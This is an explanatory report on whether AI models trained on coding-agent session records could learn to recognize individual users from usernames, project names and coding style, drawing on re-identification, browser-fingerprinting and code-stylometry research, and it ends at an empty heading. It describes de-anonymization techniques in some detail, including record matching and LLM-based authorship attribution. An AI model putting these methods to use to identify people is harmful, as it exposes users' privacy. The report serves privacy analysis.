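# Do models trained on agent transcripts learn to recognize individual users and treat them differently?

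## What a coding agent's session record contains and how it reaches training

A coding agent is a software tool that uses a large language model to do programming work for a person. The person types a request in ordinary language, and the model reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the result, often many times, before it answers. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. Each session leaves a detailed record, and the companies that run these tools use some of the records to train later models.

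Session records often contain the user's account name. On most computers, the full path of a file includes its owner's account name, as in `/home/username/projects/name`, and commands and error messages repeat such paths constantly. A model trained on a few hundred sessions from one person might learn to associate the account name with that person's projects, programming language and way of giving instructions, and then behave differently when the name appears in a new session. It could default to the right programming language, which would be a small convenience, or it could do worse work for some people than for others. No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it removes usernames from session records before training.

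The worry that models learn to recognize users and treat them differently rests on several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The records must contain enough to link them to a person. Training must store that link in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The model must then act on what it has stored. Scrubbing, which removes or replaces identifying material before training, may or may not prevent this. No published experiment appears to test all of these steps on coding-agent records, so much of the evidence comes from similar cases.

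### Inside a transcript

A transcript is the full record of one agent session: the user's prompts, the model's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. A language model can only produce text, so to act on a computer it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives the details, such as "run this command" or "replace this line in this file". An ordinary program on the user's machine carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Everything the model finds out about the machine therefore arrives as text and is recorded in the transcript.

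Users type only a small part of the record. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 real sessions with more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, an average of roughly 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Most of those dealt with files or with git, the program that tracks a project's history. About 15% of the calls read files, and 14% edited them.

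An invented example, shortened to ten events, shows how a session record is structured. Mira Varga, whose account name is `mvarga`, maintains a small program that reads data from tide gauges.

```
 1  prompt  pls fix the timezone bug in the tide parser, run the tests, no new deps!!
 2  shell   cd /home/mvarga/projects/tidegauge && git log -1
 3  output  Author: Mira Varga <mvarga@example.org>  Date: Sun Nov 8 23:41:07 2026 +0100
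 4  read    /home/mvarga/projects/tidegauge/src/parse.lua
 5  output  41:   local t = read_time(s)
 6  edit    /home/mvarga/projects/tidegauge/src/parse.lua  41:   local t = to_utc(read_time(s))
 7  shell   busted spec/parse_spec.lua
 8  output  /home/mvarga/projects/tidegauge/spec/parse_spec.lua:14: expected 22:00, got 23:00
 9  prompt  no. thats still local time, read the spec again
10  edit    /home/mvarga/projects/tidegauge/src/parse.lua  41:   local t = to_utc(read_time(s), tz)
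```

| Cue to the user | Lines | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Username `mvarga` | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Direct identifier |
| Full name and email address | 3 | Direct identifier |
| Project name `tidegauge` | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Indirect identifier |
| The Lua language and its test tool `busted` | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | Indirect identifier |
| Late hour and time zone of the last saved change | 3 | Indirect identifier |
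| Linux, from the `/home` folder | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Indirect identifier (weak) |
| Indentation of three spaces | 5, 6, 10 | Habit of style |
| "pls", "thats", doubled exclamation marks, clipped orders | 1, 9 | Habit of style |

A direct identifier is a string that names a person or an account. An indirect identifier names nobody but narrows down who the user is. For example, writing Lua code about tides narrows it down more than writing Lua alone. Varga's username appears on six of the ten lines, though she didn't type it on any of them. A user who never mentions personal details in a prompt would leave the same identifiers in the record.

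The three-space indentation is a less clear cue than it looks, because a transcript mixes the user's habits with the agent's imitation of them. Line 5 comes from Varga's existing file, but the agent wrote lines 6 and 10, matching the spacing it had just read.

Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi save their sessions as files in the user's home directory. *Agent Traces*, a guide from the model and dataset host Hugging Face, lists where these files are stored and explains how to upload them. It also warns that the files can contain local paths, command output, screenshots, passwords and other secrets, private code and personal data.

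### How training uses a transcript

Supervised fine-tuning is training on worked examples. A developer takes a transcript, preferably one that ended well, and adjusts the model's weights so that the model becomes likelier to write what the agent wrote. Models process text in tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and the procedure tries to make this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

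Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 where the model should learn to produce the token and 0 elsewhere. Developers commonly set it to 1 on the agent's messages and tool calls and to 0 on prompts and tool output.

With that mask, lines 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9 of Varga's log serve only as context. But the agent wrote the paths on lines 2, 4, 6 and 10, so the model is still trained to predict the string `mvarga`. Training only weakly encourages memorizing the name alone, because the model can usually copy it from earlier in the session. Learning what tends to follow the name would help more. Suppose Varga opens an empty folder and asks for a small web server, and nothing in the session points to Lua yet. A model that had linked `mvarga`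 with Lua would predict the agent's next line better than one that hadn't, and so have a lower loss. Training therefore favors storing the link, but we can't tell from the formula whether a model with millions of users in its data would store it for one of them.

Other uses of the same transcript change which tokens are masked. If a developer mixes transcripts into pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, every token typically becomes a target, including the email address on line 3. Baumann and colleagues propose training user simulators on real sessions. These models play the human so that developers can test agents without one, and their training targets are the user's prompts, including abbreviations such as "pls".

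Reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts. The model tries a task, something scores the attempt, and the update makes the actions in better-than-expected attempts likelier:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected score, $a_t$ is an action such as a message or a tool call, $h_t$ is the whole session so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the action. The advantage $A$ is the attempt's score minus the score that was expected. A user's transcript can supply the task, if a developer rebuilds the project and replays the opening prompt. It can also supply the score, and coding sessions are unusually informative for this purpose. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, an essay on the tools as of January 2026, points out that a chatbot user who gets a bad answer may just leave, while a programmer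 runs the tests and comes back to complain. Lines 8 and 9 of the log are this kind of feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, already trains on its users' live reactions.

Such feedback is common. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, users interrupted the agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about half of all prompts. The dataset also includes a success rating for every session, assigned by a language model. Baumann and colleagues suggest using these ratings to train reward models, which learn to predict a score that then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

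### What the companies' policies cover

The main commercial agents run their models on the provider's servers, so the provider receives every line the model reads during ordinary use. What the provider may do with that text afterward depends on the account.

Anthropic changed its rules for individuals on August 28, 2025. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't, and it excludes deleted conversations from future training. The terms don't apply to business, government and education customers or to anyone who reaches the model through the API, the interface other software uses to call it. Whatever a user chooses, Anthropic may also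 use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including to train the models its safeguards team relies on. If a user has agreed to training, the data Anthropic may use includes "the entire related conversation," according to *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). It excludes raw content from connectors, which are links to outside services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the conversation. Anthropic doesn't specify on that page whether a file that Claude Code opened with its own tools is part of the conversation, though the natural reading is that it is.

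According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company automatically de-links sessions from the user ID, such as an email address, before using them, and applies tools that "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". If a stored session is a row with two fields, an account ID and the text, de-linking empties the account field but leaves the text unchanged, so `mvarga` still appears on six lines. Only the filter could remove the name. An email address is an obvious target for the filter, and a simple rule could catch a username in a path if someone had written one. But Anthropic doesn't list what the filter treats as sensitive, so usernames may be carefully removed or not removed at all.

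The same page describes training Claude not to disclose or repeat personal data that it may have picked up. This rule covers what the model says to people, so a model could follow it fully and still use Lua whenever `mvarga` appeared in its context.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, trains AI models on Copilot users' data by default. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, from April 24, 2026 it uses inputs, outputs, code snippets and "associated context" from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. Business and Enterprise accounts are exempt. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* also lists file names, repository structures and feedback. It reports that GitHub made the change because internal tests with data from Microsoft employees had already raised the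 rate at which people accept Copilot's suggestions. GitHub does not train on stored private repositories, but it may use data that passes through Copilot while somebody works in one.

GitHub's privacy language is looser than Anthropic's. GitHub mentions filters that detect and remove sensitive data, and it de-identifies or aggregates data "when possible". The notice does not mention usernames in the text. A list of file names within a repository doesn't have to include the home directory above it, so Copilot's records may contain fewer usernames than Varga's log, but the phrase "associated context" is too vague to confirm this.

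OpenAI makes a similar distinction between individuals and businesses. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, OpenAI trains on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out, and that opting out does not affect data the company has already used. Business and API customers are excluded by default. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* found the same yes-or-no choice for Codex on a personal subscription. Google's policy depends largely on payment. Wall (2026), in *The great personal data training pipeline*, reports that outside Europe Google trains on data sent to its free developer API but not its paid one. Google anonymizes data from free-tier use of Gemini CLI, which makes it impossible to delete later. Separating a record from its account can leave the company unable to find it on request, even if the text is unchanged.

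Business exemptions keep less data out of training than they seem to. Wall puts the share of people who use AI at work through personal accounts at nearly half, and the terms of those accounts allow training. Wall writes for a company that sells an alternative, so the figure deserves some caution. Companies other than the makers of the best-known coding agents also use conversations this way. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Grok and Meta AI among the assistants that collect conversations to improve their responses.

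At least one user has asked a developer whether a model trained on his sessions. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked for almost a year with a colleague on problems related to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, and they put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the famous open problem about those equations. According to Buckmaster's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), he asked whether the model had trained on the sessions or had access to them, was told that it "did not look up user data", asked again about training and got no answer. There is no proof that de-identified data about the pair's product use contributed to the solution, but *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not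 rule this out in its first account.

That dispute concerned mathematical ideas, but the same distinction applies to recognizing users, because a model can have learned from a user's files without looking them up. Here, recognition means that a model uses associations stored in its weights to tell which user it is dealing with, whether or not it says so. A promise that a model doesn't look people up therefore doesn't rule out recognition.

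Some tools have uploaded far more than the transcript. In September 2026 a blogger analyzed ZCode, a coding agent from the Chinese company Zhipu, and found that it packaged and uploaded the user's whole project, including its full history. The reporters 林 and 郑, in *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, describe one package of about 42,000 files, most of them history. Turning off both relevant settings did not stop the upload, and one of them controlled only whether the data was used for training. Zhipu apologized and said that it destroys such data after use. A project's history is more useful than a session for linking records to people, because git stores an author name and email address with every saved change.

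### Public collections

Outsiders cannot inspect the data companies train on, so researchers depend on what developers have chosen to publish. Most public agent data cannot be used to study users because it doesn't include any. Baumann and colleagues compared SWE-chat with ten other datasets, several of them built for fine-tuning agents, and found that none of the ten includes human prompts. Eight of them record agents using tools without a person involved. A model trained on these records could learn a lot about fixing bugs but almost nothing about how individual users ask for fixes.

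SWE-chat collects sessions from developers who installed a logging tool called Entire. The tool saves each session to a separate branch of the project's repository and links it to the code that the developer finally committed to the project's history. The researchers search GitHub for public repositories that use Entire and download the logs. The collection grew from 5,851 sessions in 205 repositories in April 2026 to almost 18,000 sessions in 707 repositories by September, with 11.6 million logged events. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code.

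The *SWE-chat* sample is skewed: everyone in it chose to log their work in public, it includes no company codebases, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own repository. Sessions whose output the user discarded are often missing. The dataset's makers strip personal details from prompts and replies before release, but they describe no such step for tool calls or tool results, which contain most of the file paths in a log like Varga's. The dataset card for the first release lists both tool calls and tool results among the published entries.

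Baumann and colleagues used the link to committed code to measure how much of it the agent and the human each wrote. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, which is known as vibe coding. In 25.0% the human wrote every line and used the agent to explain code, find bugs or run git, and in 33.9% the two shared the writing. Vibe coding rose from less than 20% of sessions in February 2026 to more than 50% in the most recent months.

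These shares affect how much a model can learn about a user. When the agent writes all the code, it chooses the variable names, comments and layout of new code, except where it copies the surrounding files. The prompts, the project, the choice of language and the username in the path still come from the user. So a coding style that a model picks up from recent transcripts may be largely Claude Code's, and whatever the model learns about Varga herself would have to come mainly from cues that don't depend on who typed the code.

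## How much a path, a tab width or a language choice reveals

Some cues in a session record narrow down the user far more than others. The name `mvarga` might leave a handful of candidates, while a Linux file path could leave hundreds of thousands. A cue's anonymity set is everyone who shares it, and an observer who knows only that cue can't narrow the candidates further.

An observer who has to pick one of four candidates will be right a quarter of the time. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, average this chance over everyone in a collection of $n$ people:

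$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|S_i|}$$

Here $|S_i|$ is the size of person $i$'s anonymity set, and $\kappa$ is the share of people the observer would identify correctly. This share equals 1 if everyone is unique and $1/n$ if everyone looks the same.

A direct identifier can have a much larger anonymity set than an indirect one. The username `mike` names an account, but thousands of people may have it. Perhaps only Mira Varga uses the project name `tidegauge`, although it doesn't name a person.

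### Counting in bits

Researchers usually convert set sizes into bits. If a share $p$ of users has a cue, the cue carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among a million users takes about 20 bits, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$. The shares in this table are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Cue | Users who have it, out of one million (assumed) | Bits |
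|---|---|---|
| Tab width of four | 500,000 | 1.0 |
| A language that 1% of users write | 10,000 | 6.6 |
| Indentation of three spaces | 5,000 | 7.6 |
| A username that ten people have | 10 | 16.6 |
| A project name that one person uses | 1 | 19.9 |

The two indentation rows show that how much a cue reveals depends on its value as well as its kind. Indenting by four spaces is common and reveals almost nothing, but Varga's three spaces would reveal more than her choice of a fairly rare language.

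Usernames are one cue that researchers have measured on a large scale. For *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?*, Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues (2011) trained a simple statistical model on about 10 million eBay and Google account names to estimate how common a name is likely to be from its sequence of characters. The names averaged more than 35 bits of information, and most would be unique among a billion people. The researchers also tested roughly 16,000 usernames from their own institute, which apparently built them from first and last names. Almost 75% of those had more than 40 bits.

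Account names on personal computers probably identify people less well than eBay usernames do. eBay usernames must be unique, which pushes people toward unusual ones, but any number of people can call their laptop account `mike`. A username like `mvarga`, with an initial and an uncommon surname, is somewhere in between.

Research on browser fingerprinting, which tracks people by the technical details that their browsers send to every site, has also measured how much a time zone reveals. Varga's log gives one in the `+0100` on line 3. Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010) found that the time zone carried 3.04 bits on average among visitors to a test site. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) found 2.06 bits in a sample of Americans, who are spread across fewer time zones. The number of bits depends on the group being measured, so Varga's time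 zone would narrow things down much less in a European company's data than in an American one's.

The number of bits needed also depends on the size of the population. Fewer than 10 bits are enough to single out one of SWE-chat's 707 repositories, but singling out one of a company's 20 million users would take more than 24. If ten users in every million have the name `mvarga`, 200 of that company's users have it.

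### Why the bits can't simply be added

Suppose a tenth of users write Go and half of all users indent with tabs. Separately, those cues carry 3.3 bits and 1 bit of identifying information. Once the language is known to be Go, though, the tabs reveal almost nothing more, because Go's standard formatter indents with tabs and so nearly all Go programmers use them. Together, the two cues narrow a million users to close to 100,000, rather than the 50,000 that adding the bits would suggest. Tabs don't reveal a preferred width either, because a tab is a single character and each person's editor sets how wide it appears.

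The correct sum uses the share of people who have the second cue among those who already have the first:

$$I(a,b) = -\log_2 P(a) - \log_2 P(b \mid a)$$

For Go and tabs, $P(b \mid a)$ is nearly 1, and its logarithm is nearly 0. The formula can also give a larger number than plain addition. If one Go programmer in a hundred indents with spaces, the spaces add 6.6 bits rather than 1, and only 1,000 people remain. Eckersley saw this with browsers that blocked Flash, a once-common multimedia plug-in. Many browsers had Flash, and many didn't reveal their fonts, but few had Flash without revealing their fonts, so the blocker made people easier to recognize.

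Eckersley's data also show that a plain sum can be misleading. The separate averages for the eight measurements in the fingerprint add up to about 56 bits, while the whole fingerprint carried at least 18.1. Part of this gap arises because a sample of 470,161 browsers can't show more than 18.8 bits, however varied they are. Even so, the 56-bit sum doesn't measure how much information the fingerprint carried.

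The cues in Varga's log overlap heavily. The test tool `busted` is for Lua, so it adds little once the language is known, and her email address contains her username. If `tidegauge` alone narrows the candidates to one person, the other cues add no information about who the user is.

### Weak cues in combination

No published study appears to have measured how unique people are in coding-agent transcripts. The classic studies of uniqueness used census data, film ratings, phone locations and browsers, and later researchers corrected several of those studies' best-known numbers.

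Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, studied how to link medical records without names to a list of voters with names, using the ZIP code, sex and date of birth that both contained. In one voter list, two sexes, five ZIP codes and 100 years of birth dates made 365,000 possible combinations for only 54,805 voters, so most combinations could belong to at most one voter. Sweeney then estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of the US population was probably unique by ZIP code, sex and birth date, 53% with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county (Data Privacy Lab, *Identifiability Project*).

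Hayes (2014) reproduced the 87% with simple arithmetic. Take a ZIP code with 5,000 men and let each have one of 36,500 birth dates at random. The chance that nobody else has a given man's date is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{36{,}500}\right)^{4{,}999} \approx 0.87$$

A birth date carries 15.2 bits of information, and singling out one man in 5,000 takes 12.3. Even with almost 3 extra bits, 13% of the men share a birth date with another man in the group. The same problem arises in the example with a million users. If people were scattered at random over the possible combinations of cues, a 20-bit combination would be unique to its owner only about 39% of the time, and 99% certainty that it was unique would take nearly 27 bits. The 20-bit threshold is exact only when someone has counted how many users have the combination.

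Real populations are also less evenly spread than this. Students cluster in college towns, for example, and a 19-year-old woman in one Texas ZIP code shared her age, sex and ZIP code with 3,744 others. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's calculation and found that 61% of people were unique in the 1990 census and 63% in the 2000 census. Golle couldn't fully explain the difference from Sweeney's 87% but suspected that it came partly from how the 1990 census tabulated ZIP codes. With only the year of birth instead of the full date, 0.2% of Americans were unique.

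In Golle's count, more than a third of Americans share their ZIP code, sex and birth date with someone else. Adding up bits would have made it seem plausible that everyone is identifiable from those three facts. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, totals them at 29.7 bits, assuming independence, and singling out one American takes between 28 and 29.

Rocher and colleagues explain why averages in bits can mislead even when the sum is correct. A popular rule holds that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, but this assumes that every value is equally common. A minority of people with extremely rare values can raise the average while many others still share their values with large groups. In their model, an average of 40 bits could mean correctly identifying 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how uneven the values are. Usernames are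 probably very uneven, with many people called `admin` or `mike` and many others with unique names.

Someone can also be unique in a dataset without being identifiable by name. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes Sweeney's test on volunteers who had published their DNA through the Personal Genome Project. About 579 had given their ZIP code, sex and birth date. Using voter rolls and other public records, Sweeney's team named 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed that 97% of those names were right, allowing for nicknames. The rest may well have been unique, but the team had no matching record with a name on it.

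#### Films and places

A demographic record has a few fields that everybody fills in, whereas a list of films, purchases or software libraries is sparse. Each person has only a few of the thousands of possible entries, and some entries are rare. Coding sessions are more like these lists, since each user works with a small number of the world's projects and libraries.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, studied about 100 million film ratings from 480,189 subscribers, which Netflix had released with the names removed. They assumed that an attacker knows a few of one subscriber's ratings, possibly with mistakes. Their algorithm scores each record by how well it matches those ratings, giving more weight to rarely rated films, and accepts the best match only if it beats the runner-up by a wide margin. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong,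 with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%.

In those tests, Narayanan and Shmatikov drew the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves and added errors, so the 99% figure measures how distinctive the records were. They also compared the records with the public ratings of a few dozen IMDb users and found strong matches for two. They had no way to confirm who those two were, and they called the test a proof of concept. They also warn against multiplying the information in one film by the number of films, because the same people tend to watch the same things. Programmers' choices of libraries are correlated in the same way.

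In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of location data from 1.5 million phone users. They found that four points, each consisting of a phone antenna and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of people.

Critics objected that a person who is unique among a million people might not be unique in a whole country. One critic, El Emam, estimated that only 1% would be unique in a dataset of about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this with data on a million people. El Emam's method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one perfect double, which gives the lowest possible estimate. Applied to a sample of 200,000 people with two points each, the method predicted that 30% would be unique among the million, but the true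 figure was about 70%. The paper's own model estimates that four points would make 93% of people unique in a population of 60 million. The researchers could prove only that the share is at least 22% with four points, or at least 87% with five, and the proof assumes that people move independently of one another.

The answer to the critics is convincing for location data, but the exact percentages vary between datasets. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, China, and that further points raised this only to about 80%. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports that in a Japanese dataset of 100,000 people, 13% were unique with one point and about 97% with two. Farzanehfar and colleagues found that their model overestimated uniqueness when they made all places or all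 hours equally likely, much as adding bits does.

#### Browsers

Eckersley's browser study is the closest of these to coding agents, because a browser fingerprint consists of software versions and settings that people never meant to identify them. Of the 470,161 browsers in the study, 83.6% were unique. But the visitors had come to a website about privacy, many of them through technology news sites, and such people have unusual setups. *Hiding in the Crowd*, a 2018 study by Gómez-Boix and colleagues, collected 2,067,942 fingerprints from one of the fifteen biggest French websites. According to Berke and colleagues, only 33.6% of those were unique, although an earlier study that took the same 17 measurements from volunteers had found 90% for desktop computers.

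Part of the difference comes from the population, since the French visitors mostly shared a time zone. Browser makers have also reduced what their software reveals. Chromium, which underlies Google Chrome, now returns a fixed list of plug-ins rather than the user's own. SWE-chat was also collected from volunteers, so any estimate from it would have the same problem as Eckersley's sample.

### How long a cue lasts and how often it appears

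A cue can be very informative and still be useless for recognizing somebody later. Line 3 of Varga's log gives the time of her last saved change to the second, and hardly anyone else will have saved a change in that second. But that time goes out of date as soon as she saves another change. Months can pass between a session and the release of a model trained on it, so a cue has to last at least that long to help the model recognize the user.

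Browser researchers measure how long a fingerprint lasts separately from how unique it is. Berke and colleagues cite a study in which half of the browsers' fingerprints changed in less than five days and 80% in less than ten. *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020) found that, on average, more than 91% of a fingerprint's parts stayed the same after nearly six months. These results are consistent because a fingerprint changes whenever any one of its parts does. For example, if ten independent cues each have a 95% chance of lasting the month, all ten last only about 60% of the time.

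An observer can still follow a person whose fingerprint has changed by accepting a near match. Eckersley wrote a crude program that looked for an earlier fingerprint differing in only one of the eight measurements. For returning visitors whose fingerprint had changed, it picked the right earlier fingerprint in 65% of cases, made no guess in 35% and was wrong in 0.56%. Varga could change her username and still be easy to follow if she kept her project, language and three-space indentation.

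How often a cue appears is separate from how much it reveals. After `mvarga` has appeared once in a session, repeating it reveals nothing more about who the user is. But each repetition is another chance for training to connect the name with the text around it, so a moderately informative cue on every other line may affect a model more than a perfectly identifying one that appears once. The ratings below are rough judgments, and the last column counts the lines in Varga's ten-line log that contain each cue.

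| Cue | Information | How long it lasts | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username `mvarga` | High | Usually years | 6 |
| Project name `tidegauge` | Very high if nobody else uses it | As long as the project | 5 |
| Lua and its test tool | Moderate | Often years | 5 |
| Linux | Low | Often years | 5 |
| Exact time of the last saved change | Very high | Until the next change | 1 |

### Hard cases

The username `ubuntu` is the default account name on rented servers that run Ubuntu Linux, so it does little to identify an individual. If 2% of a million users work on such servers, the name provides 5.6 bits of information and narrows the user down to 20,000 people. It can still affect a model's behavior without singling anyone out. Those 20,000 people probably do more server administration than average, so a model could learn to associate the name with that kind of work. With any shared name, a model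 would learn something like the average of everyone who has it. If ten people are called `mvarga` and one of them uses Lua, the name is a poor predictor of whether a user works in Lua.

Some agents run inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own file system, where every path starts with `/workspace`. These paths reveal only that the user works in such a container. Using one would remove the most common cue in Varga's log, but the git command on line 2 would still print her name and email address.

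Identifying one user among a million takes about 20 bits of information. If a team of eight shares an unusual formatter setup, its code style could provide almost 17 of those bits. The style identifies the team but can't distinguish its members, so a model that reacted to it would treat all eight alike.

One person with two machines causes the opposite problem. Varga might be `mvarga` on her laptop and `mira` at work, so a count of usernames would count her twice. Linking her two sets of sessions would require another cue, such as the same email address in git. If her employer's contract keeps work sessions out of training, a model could learn a fair amount about `mvarga` and nothing about `mira`.

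A project name that only one person uses singles out that person as well as a username does, even though it doesn't name them. It does so less reliably if a second developer joins or a stranger picks the same name, and it no longer singles out Varga once she moves to another project. Until then, deleting `mvarga` from every line of her log would still leave the project name `tidegauge` on five of them.

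## What re-identification research predicts for agent logs

Suppose an analyst has a year of Mira Varga's session records and receives a new record from an unknown user. Linkage means establishing that the new record comes from the same person, even if nobody knows her name. Re-identification means attaching a name or account to a record that no longer has one. No published study appears to have tested either on coding-agent transcripts, but researchers have tested both on other material, such as program code, chatbot prompts and forum posts, and some of their results should carry over.

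In all of these studies, the analyst can compare the old and new records directly, but a trained model starts a session with only its weights. The studies therefore show how much the records reveal about a user, which may be far more than a model learns from them.

### Naming the right person and noticing when nobody fits

In closed-set identification, the analyst knows that the author of the unknown record is among the candidates and picks the best match. Open-set verification also requires the analyst to decide whether the best match is good enough, because the author may not be among the candidates.

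An analyst can be good at identification and bad at verification. Suppose a program gives Varga's new session a similarity of 0.31 to her old ones and at most 0.30 to anybody else's, so it identifies her correctly. A stranger's session then scores 0.35 against Varga's records because the stranger also writes Lua. Any cutoff low enough to accept Varga's own session will also accept the stranger's.

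In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it a Java program and one code sample from each of ten programmers, and asked which of the ten, if any, had written the program. When the author was among the ten, GPT-4o named the right person 98 times in 100. When the author was absent, it still named somebody 85 times in 100. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer false identifications (46 in 100) but also fewer correct ones (88 in 100).

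The damage from false matches depends on how often the author is absent. Precision is the share of the analyst's matches that are correct, and Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, express it as

$$\text{Precision}(\pi) = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR} + \pi\cdot\text{FMR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPIR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of unknown records whose author is among the candidates. Of those records, the analyst matches a share TPR (recall) to the right person and a share FMR to the wrong one. Of the remaining records, whose authors are not among the candidates, the analyst matches a share FPIR to some candidate.

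Based on GPT-4o's results, slightly more than half of the names it gives would be right if the true author were among the candidates half the time. If the author were among them once in 100 cases, only about 1% of the names would be right. The closed-set score is 98% either way.

### Habits in code

Stylometry infers who wrote a text or a program from habits of style. Layout habits include using tabs or spaces, leaving blank lines, and putting an opening brace on its own line. Lexical habits include the choice of variable names, favorite keywords, and the number of comments. Syntactic habits are the ways a programmer combines constructs such as loops and `if` statements. Researchers measure these by parsing the program into a syntax tree, in which an `if` statement is a node with its condition and branches beneath it. The tree shows how deeply somebody nests loops and what they usually put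 inside them. An automatic formatter erases most layout habits but leaves the tree unchanged.

In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) combined all of these habits to identify who wrote C++ solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Trained on about eight short files per person, their classifier was right for 98% of files among 250 programmers and about 93% among 1,600. Of the 928 most useful features, 44% were syntactic, only 1% were layout, and the rest were lexical. Layout's share was small because the researchers had defined only six layout features, nearly all of which made the list.

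Some of a programmer's style survives even compilation, which turns source code into machine instructions and discards comments and spacing. Follow-up work quoted in *De-Anonymizing Users from their Coding Styles* (2016) identified who wrote compiled programs with 96% accuracy among 20 programmers and 52% among 600.

Programming contests make stylometry easier. All contestants solve the same problems, so the subject of a program can't reveal its author, but many contestants reuse the same blocks of code in every solution. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) finds strong repeated patterns in contest code, including whole templates, and a weaker signal in students' finished programs. It describes authorship as "context-dependent consistency" and cautions that contest results don't establish how well the methods work on collaborative or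 long-lived projects.

Language models have raised accuracy, but their results show the same limits. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) fine-tuned seven code models on about 12,000 samples from 463 developers. On five datasets from Code Jam and GitHub, the models averaged 96% accuracy. On a sixth, from the practice site LeetCode, they averaged 67%, and the best model reached 74%.

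Sample length explains part of the drop. The best model was right for half of the LeetCode samples of 50 tokens or fewer and for 82% of those between 501 and 1,000 tokens. Dipongkor and colleagues recommend at least 200 tokens for reliable results. The edit on line 6 of Varga's log has around 15 tokens.

Programmers are also harder to identify when they write similar solutions. Many LeetCode problems have one efficient answer that nearly everybody uses, and Dipongkor and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy averaged 64% for C++ and 94% for C#. But their dataset has 142 C++ authors and only four C# authors. A C# program therefore has only four possible authors, so the 94% may depend more on the language than on style.

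Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro without training them for the task. Shown two programs and asked whether one person wrote both, the models were right about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To identify an author among 500 C++ programmers, the researchers split the candidates into groups of up to 12, had the model pick the closest match in each group, and repeated this with the winners until one was left. With a single sample per person, this method found the right author 65% to 66% of the time. GPT-4o reached 68.7% with 686 Java programmers, and each search cost about $1.50. The models were given every candidate's code, so these results don't show that a model can name authors from memory.

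### Habits in prompts

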